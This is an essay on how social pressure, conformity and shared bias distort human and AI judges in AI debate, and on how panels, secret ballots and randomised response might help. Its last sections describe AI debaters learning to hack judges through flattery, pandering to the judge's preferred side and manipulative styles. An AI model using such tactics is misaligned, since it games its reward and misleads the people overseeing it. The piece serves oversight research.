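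Once honest judges start hiding their support for Bali, votes for Alaska become less informative too. In the extreme case, the manager learns nothing from any vote. The manager could avoid this by not tracking how each judge voted, but tracking sometimes makes freeloaders behave better to protect their reputations, and their votes help to expose them. Morris finds that tracking can leave the manager better or worse off, depending on the model's parameters.

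His result also depends on listeners suspecting bias in only one direction. If the manager also worried about judges who always vote for Alaska, an honest judge could vote either way without looking worse. But when there are more than two possible answers, suspicion of bias in both directions pushes people toward the middle answers, so judges who report probabilities might stay close to 50%.

The model also assumes that the adviser can't prove what they saw. A debate judge partly can, because others can read the transcript. Someone who votes for Bali can point to the sentence about expedited passports. But they can't prove how convincing they found it, so a close debate still puts their reputation at risk.

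*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts will sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputations. In the model in *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2021), norms about what people may say can also change what they believe, through persuasion and motivated reasoning. A judge who keeps endorsing a false but socially acceptable answer may eventually come to believe it.

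### Private and public answers

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured how much people hide their views, which none of these models does. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, trigger warnings and reparations for slavery. He promised one randomly chosen group complete anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers and names.

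The public answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer than the private ones to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. This shift was modest, but moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals did, so students who gave the same public answer could have quite different private ones. A reader therefore couldn't correct for the shift by subtracting the same amount from every answer. Braghieri estimated that public answers revealed 25% to 50% less about the students' characteristics and their choices in tasks with money at stake. According to Orlando in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, the published study covered two campuses and put the loss at 30% to 50%.

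A laboratory that knew social pressure was distorting its judges' verdicts might estimate the average distortion and correct for it, but it still wouldn't know which judges had changed their answers. In Braghieri's study, other students predicted the average shift fairly well, but most failed to see that the shift depended mainly on political ideology.

### Correcting a mistaken norm

People sometimes hide a view that most of their group shares, a case of pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied this among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63% of their group would agree,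 and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then told a random half of the men how their group had really answered. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who hadn't seen the results, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who had. The share rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had underestimated the others' support, and didn't change significantly among the rest.

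The effect was still visible three to five months later, when 16.2% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. The share whose wives had such a job was 9.4% among the informed men and 7.4% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a job done from home and a better-paid version outside it. Telling women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the outside job from 18% to about 33%.

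This suggests an easy remedy, though nobody seems to have tried it in AI debate. If most of the office privately thinks a beach resort is fine, someone could poll them anonymously and publish the result before the judge votes. But this works only when people have misread the norm. If 80% of the office really does find the resort indecent, publishing that figure gives the judge more reason to write "Alaska".

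The question also has to match the specific issue. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the finding among students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. Similarly, colleagues who approve of beach holidays in general may still object to this particular one.

### What debaters would learn to avoid

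Suppose Blue's best argument for Bali is that the staff are exhausted and a beach would be the best rest. It convinces 80 of every 100 judges, but half of those won't endorse in writing something so self-indulgent, so it wins only 40 debates. A weaker argument about flight prices convinces 55 judges, and all of them will endorse it. Training will teach Blue to talk about flight prices. The right answer still wins, but judges hear the weaker argument for it instead of the better one.

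If people in the office object to Bali itself, changing the argument doesn't help. Blue's better argument convinces the judge in 80 debates out of 100, but half of those judges will still write "Alaska", so Blue wins only 40. Training then rewards the wrong answer, even though most judges know the right one.

No experiment on AI debate has tested this prediction. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even if helpful. But the models weren't debating, and they could have picked up this habit from something other than human ratings.

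Replacing the human judge with an AI model may not remove the problem. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared language models' and people's answers to questions from a 2020 American election survey. GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the socially desirable answer on most questions. Llama-70B erred differently, often choosing one of the two opposite answers where people more often chose the middle one.

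### Norms that help

Some arguments should lose even if they persuade people. Braghieri notes that society is usually better off when people don't spread instructions for making simple explosives. A judge who refuses to reward a debater for including such instructions isn't biased in the relevant sense.

Social norms can also help the honest side. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. The name alone changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest a debate about whether to call an applicant back. A debater who argued against someone because of their name would sound obviously racist, which might persuade at least some judges not to discriminate. Here, a judge who fears endorsing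 a racist argument is pushed towards the right answer.

But under the same norm, a debater could learn to disguise the argument. Irving and Askell warn that an AI system might learn to make policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing. A judge who would never endorse the open version might accept the coded one, particularly if it gives them a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do.

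### Rating guidelines

Laboratories also set their own norms. They often tell raters what to reward and penalise, and experimenters can tell debate judges to penalise departures from a format. Such rules make verdicts more consistent, and a judge isn't biased for following a rule that everybody agreed to. However, the judge is then deciding who won under the rules, which may differ from who was right.

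In the staff trip debate, a rule to "penalise insults" would apply equally to both sides, and an honest debater could easily obey it. A rule to "penalise arguments for spending company money on leisure" would hurt the case for Bali far more than the case for Alaska. A judge who follows the second rule and awards the debate to Alaska has done the job properly, but the laboratory makes a mistake if it then trains the debaters as though the judge had found Alaska to be the right answer.

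Judges may also apply a rule more widely than its writers intended. A crowd worker who needs researchers to approve their work can defend almost any verdict by citing the guidelines, which is easier than defending "I found Blue more convincing". If a guideline discourages a certain kind of claim, a cautious worker may penalise true statements that resemble it. Morris's social scientist faced much the same problem.

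A laboratory could ask judges separately which answer is true and whether either debater broke a rule. It could then penalise rule-breaking without recording a false verdict about the facts. It could also use debates with known answers to check whether a rule takes more wins from honest debaters than from dishonest ones. Both ideas are untested, and the first won't help a judge who is afraid to say which answer is true.

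### Asking without exposing anyone

One way survey researchers can question such a judge is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) reviews the method. Suppose a laboratory asks a large group of judges, "Was Bali the right answer?" Each judge tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. Nobody else knows whether a judge answered the question or followed the second toss, so a judge who said "yes" can always attribute the answer to the coin.

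The laboratory can still work out what the group thinks. Half of the judges answer truthfully, and a quarter say "yes" because of the coin. If x is the true share who favour Bali,

share saying "yes" = 0.5x + 0.25.

If 55% say "yes", then x = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 60%.

This protection requires more judges. Dividing by 0.5 doubles any sampling error, and halving it again takes four times as many people. To estimate a true share of 60% to within 10 points, 95% of the time, a laboratory would need about 92 judges who answered openly and honestly, but about 380 who used the coin.

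The method also can't recover any one judge's verdict, because each answer has a one in four chance of being the opposite of what the judge thinks. In this example, a judge who said "yes" has an 82% chance of really favouring Bali, compared with 60% before they answered. That is too uncertain to count as their verdict, but it also means the coin only partly hides their view.

Training may not need each verdict to be right, however. The coin favours neither side, so its errors average out over many debates, while errors from fear do not. If 60% of judges privately favour the honest debater but only 40% will say so openly, training on open verdicts rewards dishonesty. With the coin, the honest debater wins 55% of the time, which is a weaker signal than 60% but still rewards honesty.

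All of this assumes that judges follow the coin toss. Some people in these surveys have admitted changing an assigned "yes" because they didn't want to incriminate themselves falsely. If half of the judges assigned a "yes" said "no" instead, the laboratory would count 42.5% "yes" answers and conclude that only 35% favoured Bali.

A list experiment does not need a coin. The laboratory gives one random group of judges four harmless statements about the debate and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same four plus "Bali was the right answer". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% favour Bali. This method is easier to explain, but a judge who agrees with all five statements reveals that they favour Bali. It can also need far more people. Matching the precision of the previous example would take about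 1,700 judges if each harmless statement splits them evenly and independently. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, criticise this comparison of averages as inefficient.

Indirect questions are useful only if people hide their answers when asked directly. Zhou (2019) gives an example from Nicaragua, where 2.4% of people reported vote buying when asked directly and an estimated 24.3% when asked indirectly. But when Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in their national survey, support for women working outside the home was 80%, almost the same as the 82% found by asking directly. The Saudi men were willing to give their own opinion in an anonymous survey, and their mistake was mainly in judging what others thought.

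## Are several judges better than one?

A laboratory that doesn't trust a single judge can combine several judges' verdicts on the same debate. Such a panel can cancel out its members' separate mistakes, but it can also make a shared mistake look more certain.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers. Each judge is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The majority is then right with probability

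P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A shared bias can move a panel from the middle column to the last one. In the staff trip debate, where Bali is the right answer, every judge might believe that passport offices miss all their deadlines. If that lowers each judge's chance of choosing Bali from 60% to 40%, a panel of seven will choose it 29% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost never will.

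Most biases affect only some questions. Suppose a laboratory's judges are right 80% of the time on half of its topics, but only 40% of the time on the other half, where they share a false belief. A single judge is right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote of seven judges is right only 63% of the time, because voting corrects their mistakes on the first half of the topics and reinforces them on the second. With 101 judges the figure falls to 51%, which is worse than a single judge.

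When judges tend to be wrong on the same questions, their errors are correlated. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. However large the panel, the result never exceeds 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven model families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither; they did not judge debates. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and the best single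 model 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On the same kinds of question, Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people's mistakes may overlap less than models' do. But the annotators' majority vote defined the right answers, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

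Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same model, which makes five votes worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used panels of small models to mark answers to test questions, and the best panel of three beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

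The number of effective votes can still make a panel look better than it is. In the example with two kinds of topic, the correlation is only 0.17 and the formula gives 101 judges nearly six effective votes, but their majority does worse than one judge. This can happen because the formula measures how much random scatter is left after averaging, not whether the majority is right.

### Two reasons to conform

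Judges can start with independent opinions and lose that independence once they hear one another. The best-known demonstration comes from experiments the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s. A student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone got this wrong less than 1% of the time. But everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and on trials where they all gave the same wrong answer, the students gave it too about 37% of the time.

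People erred on about 14% of these trials when two others opposed them and about 32% when three did, but larger majorities added little. When one ally gave the right answer, they made roughly a quarter as many errors. This suggests that a judge who dissents alone on a panel is in a much weaker position than one who dissents with a colleague.

Some of Asch's students said afterwards that they had thought the group must be right. Others had known it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called these two kinds of conformity informational and normative influence, terms psychologists still use. Informational influence means accepting other people's answers as evidence about the truth. Normative influence means going along with what others expect, usually to avoid their disapproval.

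Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line experiment with students who sat behind partitions and answered anonymously. They conformed less than students who sat face to face, but they still conformed somewhat, as one would expect if they treated the others' answers as evidence. When the experimenters promised a prize to the groups that made the fewest errors, conformity rose, although copying the others made the group less accurate. A laboratory that pays a panel of judges a team bonus for accuracy could therefore make their votes less independent. Students conformed much less when they wrote down an answer before hearing the others, even when they knew nobody else would see it.

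Informational influence can undermine a panel even if no judge cares about colleagues' approval. Suppose each judge's own impression is right 60% of the time, and the judges vote aloud in turn. The first two vote for Alaska. The third judge's own impression favors Bali, but the two earlier votes outweigh it, so the third judge sensibly votes for Alaska too. Every later judge is in the same position. The panel may record seven votes for Alaska, even though those votes reveal only two judges' impressions.

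If judges who are torn follow their own impression, seven of them voting in turn will be right 68% of the time, compared with 71% if they vote separately. With 101 judges, the figures are 69% and 98%. Voting in turn is less accurate because later judges follow earlier votes over their own impressions, which economists call an information cascade. Reputational herding can make it worse, but these figures assume that each judge is only trying to be right.

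### Seeing answers and hearing reasons

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested informational influence almost on its own. They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in isolated cubicles, and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. The researchers paid them only for estimates close to the truth, so they earned nothing by agreeing with the others.

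The students who saw others' estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range of estimates, so the range was a misleading guide to where it lay.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use in their analysis shows how individuals can improve without improving the group:

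squared error of the average = average squared error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. Say three judges give Bali, the right answer, probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. They then see one another's reports and all move to 0.6. The average judge is now more accurate, because the average squared error has fallen from 0.187 to 0.16. But the panel's average hasn't changed, and three hesitant and conflicting opinions now look like agreement.

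*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) found that social influence can make estimates more accurate when people discuss a question. The researchers asked a live audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then spent a minute agreeing on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. The error in people's own estimates fell by 31%. On questions the groups had not discussed, answering a second time improved the crowd's average by less than 3%.

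The students in Zurich saw only one another's numbers, while the audience could exchange reasons. When Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked how the groups had reached agreement, sharing arguments got the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded most confident, a less reassuring way to agree, also scored above 6.

The agreed answer of one group was no more accurate than the average of five people's separate first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten people's. Discussion improved accuracy only when the answers of three or more groups were averaged. It made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging across groups still cancelled out errors. Twenty judges in four separate rooms might therefore do better than twenty in one room,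 but this experiment gives little reason to expect a single panel of five judges to gain from talking.

Later work makes it harder to call social influence good or bad in general. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found the effect depends jointly on how people's initial estimates are distributed and how much the network centres on a few people.

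According to *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), when people choose between two options, social influence tends to enlarge the majority, whether or not it is right, even while it improves their underlying estimates. Suppose a staff trip leaves in 15 days and a passport will actually take 14. Five judges estimate that the passport will take 13, 14, 19, 21 and 23 days. Their average is 18, and three of the five think it will be late. After comparing estimates, they settle on 16, 16, 17, 18 and 18. The average has improved to 17, but now all five think the passport will be late. A laboratory that recorded only the verdicts would see the wrong majority grow from three to five and miss the improvement in the estimates.

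### Panels of people in AI debate

None of these studies of conformity and estimation involved AI debate. Carro and colleagues tested panels in AI debate, and their results from human judges are the most direct evidence so far.

About half of these judges started with a false general belief, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, such as two accounts of American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Balancing the beliefs let the researchers see debate correct mistakes as well as cause them.

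When judges working alone changed their answers after a debate, most moved to the right one. Of 92 judges, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way, which brought accuracy to 57.6%. Consultancy moved 18 of 80 judges away from the right answer and 16 towards it, but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. When the researchers tested a separate group on a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy was 58.4%, which they could not distinguish from guessing.

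The experiments also tried four ways of using several judges:

| Procedure | Accuracy before debate | After debate | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three people | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

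The researchers formed the voting panels afterwards by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining the answers they had given before any discussion. The panel members never met, so they couldn't conform to one another's answers, but the results don't show how people behave when they know they are on a panel.

Accuracy rose by about 19 points for both kinds of vote, more than for judges working alone. This is partly because of Condorcet's theorem, which shows that majority voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each right less than half of the time and raises it when they are right more than half of the time. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 48% of people were right before the debate and 59% afterwards, so voting widens the gap by lowering the first figure and raising the second. The final accuracy is a better guide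 than the rise to what a laboratory would gain. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time should produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed.

Confidence weighting gave the highest final accuracy, but it got only two more groups right than a plain majority vote (47 instead of 45), the same lead it had before the debate. The difference between 65.3% and the 57.6% for single judges could also easily be due to chance with samples of this size. So these results favour voting, but they don't show which kind of vote is best.

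Discussion among human judges did not improve accuracy. After the debate, groups of two to four judges talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, while one of the researchers encouraged everyone to take part. Of 127 judges, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 afterwards, because seven abandoned the right answer and six switched to it. The judges' confidence still rose from 66 to 71, much as it did among the students in Zurich.

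It is hard to tell whether the chat failed to persuade the judges or came too late to give them new information. They had already read two capable AI systems' best arguments, whereas the audience that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower could learn only from each other. The judges had also committed to an answer before talking, which Deutsch and Gerard found makes people harder to persuade. Few judges changed their minds, so the experiment gives little sign that people conformed to a majority. The researchers didn't vary whether judges knew one another or had a reputation to protect.

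### Panels of AI judges

AI judges changed their answers more readily when they discussed a debate. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven models and used a prompt to give each model a true or a false general belief. One side always had one more judge than the other, so panels of seven split four to three. After the debate, the judges shared their main points, replied to one another and gave a final verdict.

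Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree led more minority judges to switch sides (53.8%, up from 25.1%) and fewer majority judges to do so (5.1%, down from 8.2%). It also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop in accuracy came from panels in which most judges held the true belief. Part of it may be due to the scoring, because the researchers counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong.

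If the better argument won these discussions, a judge who was right but outnumbered should hold out more often than one who was wrong and outnumbered. In panels of identical models, the opposite happened:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
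| Seven diverse models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference among identical models was not statistically significant, and the reversal in diverse panels was significant only with seven judges. Still, discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% and lowered the accuracy of identical ones from 50.9% to 48.1%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change final accuracy under any procedure.

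Carro and colleagues call their results on panels preliminary. The diverse panels mixed different models with different demographic personas, so it is unclear which of these helped, and the researchers did not test voting in diverse panels. They told each model to hold a belief sincerely but to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so some changes in belief may reflect how models resolve conflicting instructions. Some AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, unlike in the situations scalable oversight is meant for.

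Other limits apply to the human panels too. The questions required specialist knowledge but not long chains of reasoning, and no domain expert had checked the statements. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, so the experiments did not test what happens when a debater can choose its claim and look for one that the whole panel would get wrong.

### Should votes be public?

Panel members who know that outsiders will read their words have reason to prepare and to be careful about what they say. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, measured both effects in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

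The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings, although Greenspan had told Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

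Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, since interest-rate discussions also change with the economy. Newer members have more to gain or lose from their reputations because outsiders know less about them.

After the change, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which members prepare for in advance. This suggests that they prepared more. In the less scripted discussion of what to do about interest rates, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and expressed less disagreement. The researchers interpret this as conformity.

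Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by how much other members, and Greenspan in particular, later took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as strong as the conformity. However, a member can raise a topic that colleagues take up without being right about it, and the study did not measure whether the committee made better decisions.

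The change concerned transcripts of discussions, so it provides no direct evidence about secret ballots. For AI debate, it suggests that judges could write their reasons before meeting, knowing that an outside reader will see them, and then talk without a published record. Junior judges probably most need the protection of an unpublished discussion. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement in AI debate.

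### Choosing how a panel should decide

Having judges vote before any discussion takes little effort and has the best support. It stops cascades and gives the laboratory independent verdicts even if the later discussion goes badly. The judges can then discuss the debate and vote again, and the laboratory can compare the two votes on debates with known answers to find out whether discussion helps its judges. A first vote may make judges more stubborn when a colleague has a good point. It would therefore be better to ask for a probability than a verdict, because moving from 70% to 45% may feel less like publicly backing down than changing sides does.

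Secret ballots address normative influence. A judge who privately favours Bali can vote for it without the office finding out, as long as the count doesn't reveal the vote. On a panel of three, a unanimous result reveals how everybody voted, so the laboratory should announce only the winner, or combine the votes of several panels before announcing anything. Secrecy doesn't stop informational influence if the judges have already heard one another's opinions. It also removes outside scrutiny, as it did in figure skating, unless an auditor can see each judge's record.

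The Delphi method combines anonymity with discussion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, including Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, developed it in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends back a summary of the answers, usually with the reasons but without names, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The final result is normally an average or median, so the experts don't have to agree.

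A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The tasks were mostly forecasting rather than judging arguments. The Zurich experiment resembled a Delphi process in which participants didn't see each other's reasons. Their answers converged and they became more confident, but not significantly more accurate. So in AI debate, it seems important for the coordinator to pass on judges' reasons, such as "Red never answered the point about expedited passports", and perhaps to leave out how many judges favour each side.

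Diverse panels help most when judges share a bias, but only if the panel members differ in that bias. In the earlier example, each judge was right on 80% of debates on half of the topics and 40% on the other half, and seven such judges together were right 63% of the time. If the laboratory could find a second group of judges with the opposite pattern, a panel with four judges from one group and three from the other would be right 73% of the time, although the average judge would be no better than before. Adding more judges from both groups would keep improving the result.

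Recruiting seven people of different ages, or seven models from different companies, won't make a panel more accurate if they all make the same mistakes. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Before relying on a panel, a laboratory can check for shared mistakes by measuring the correlation between judges' errors on debates with known answers. But safety researchers who all hope that a scheme works will look independent on most questions and still make the same mistake about whether it works.

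**Confidence weighting** gives more influence to judges who are surer of their answers. If judges' errors are independent, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six 60% judges to outvote one 90% judge. A laboratory that doesn't know p has to rely on the judge's stated confidence.

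Weighting judges by their confidence worked fairly well for people in AI debate. Among the human judges that Carro and colleagues analysed, 61% were right after the debate, as were 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more. But AI judges with a false belief in their prompt were usually more confident when they were wrong. The same could happen to people whose false belief is older and stronger than any in these experiments. Weighting by confidence also lets judges who want to look competent, or who want their own side to win, gain influence by overstating their confidence. Weighting by each judge's past accuracy is safer, if the laboratory has enough similar questions with known answers.

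Another option is to give more weight to people who keep their answer after seeing what others think. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes this for numerical estimates, on the grounds that people with good information have less reason to change their answer. Navajas and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind on their own data, and it was less accurate than the answers the groups had agreed on. A drawback in AI debate would be that a judge who never changes position may be loyal to their department rather than well informed.

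## What do AI debaters learn from a biased judge?

Mixing judges or weighting their votes changes which verdicts a panel gives. During training, the debaters also adapt to whatever the panel rewards, so a bias that makes a few verdicts wrong at the start may make many more wrong by the end.

### How a small lean becomes a strategy

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common if it helps a debater win, whatever the reason it helps and whether or not the judge notices it. Suppose that in 1% of staff trip debates, Red happens to praise the judge's department. The praise has nothing to do with passports, but it raises Red's chance of winning from 50% to 52%.

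In a simple model of training, a behaviour spreads in proportion to how often it wins. Each round multiplies the odds that Red will praise the department by 52/50, or 1.04, so after n rounds the odds are

(1/99) × 1.04ⁿ.

Red praises the department in half of its debates after about 117 rounds and in 99% after about 234. Real training algorithms work at different speeds, but they also make Red praise the department more often.

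No single judge could notice an effect of two points. A researcher would need about 10,000 debates with the praise and 10,000 without to detect it reliably. Training can act on the effect even if nobody detects it, because thousands of small adjustments add up while random differences between debates mostly cancel out.

Win rates may not reveal the problem either. If Blue learns to praise the department too, the effects cancel and each debater wins half the time again. Both keep doing it, because whichever stopped would lose two points. The flattery wastes the judge's time but doesn't favour either answer. A bias does more harm when only one debater can use it. If the department has been campaigning for Alaska, for example, only Red can appeal to the judge's loyalty.

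Judge hacking of this kind is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. A rough test for judge hacking is whether a tactic works as well for a wrong answer as for a right one. Flattery does, but a clear explanation often doesn't, because it makes mistakes in the reasoning easier to see.

In a recursive debate, the debaters keep splitting a question into smaller ones until the judge has to settle only one of them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

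### Choosing the side the judge prefers

A debater that can choose which answer to defend can try to please the judge by picking the one the judge favors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. The researchers collected 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, on which each of four models kept its answer even when the wording changed. They treated that answer as the model's belief.

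Each model then read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer, and chose a side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty before revenge might face a vindictive judge. The models often abandoned their own answer for the one that suited the judge, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge.

Nobody had trained these models to debate, so they already had this habit. The vindictive judge was fictional, and the verdicts came from another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the habit wins debates, and the debaters persuaded Haiku more often when they defended the answer they believed. But a person who really held the described views might well have rewarded them for switching, and training would then have made switching more common.

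Having an opponent did not reliably discourage the models from pandering. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often when they were the judge's only adviser, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The experimenters always assigned the opponent the opposite side. If both debaters had been free to choose, they might both have defended the answer the judge wanted.

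Many experiments avoid this by assigning each debater a side. But a debater assigned to defend Bali can still choose arguments that suit the judge, even without a description of the judge. If most of a laboratory's judges are safety researchers who hope that a scheme works, the debaters will learn from the verdicts which arguments such people like.

### Styles that sway people

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* provides the best measurement of how much style influences human judges in AI debate. In this study, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style: anchoring the judge on an early point, faulty logic, professional jargon or extra length. The other four debates were plain. Debaters used each style to argue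 for the right answer as often as for the wrong one.

As a group, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the simple model of training, a style with an advantage of that size would spread from 1% of debates to half of them in about 29 rounds. The estimates for single styles ran from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which styles worked.

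The researchers also filtered the debates, keeping a manipulated debate only if the style moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of these styles in unselected debates. But training also favours arguments that sway the judge, and this filtering is a crude version of that process. The debates were selected using AI judges and still swayed people, which matters because laboratories are likely to train debaters mostly against models of human judges.

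The study shows that human judges would reward debaters for using these styles. The experimenters told the debaters which styles to use, however, so it doesn't show that debaters would discover them on their own.

Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the style. Those who could were less likely to have voted for that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they answered after voting, and people who have just rejected a side may find it easier to call that side biased.

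Speaking order may have mattered even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the AI judge instead favoured whoever spoke second. A laboratory that doesn't vary the order could reward a debater for when it speaks.

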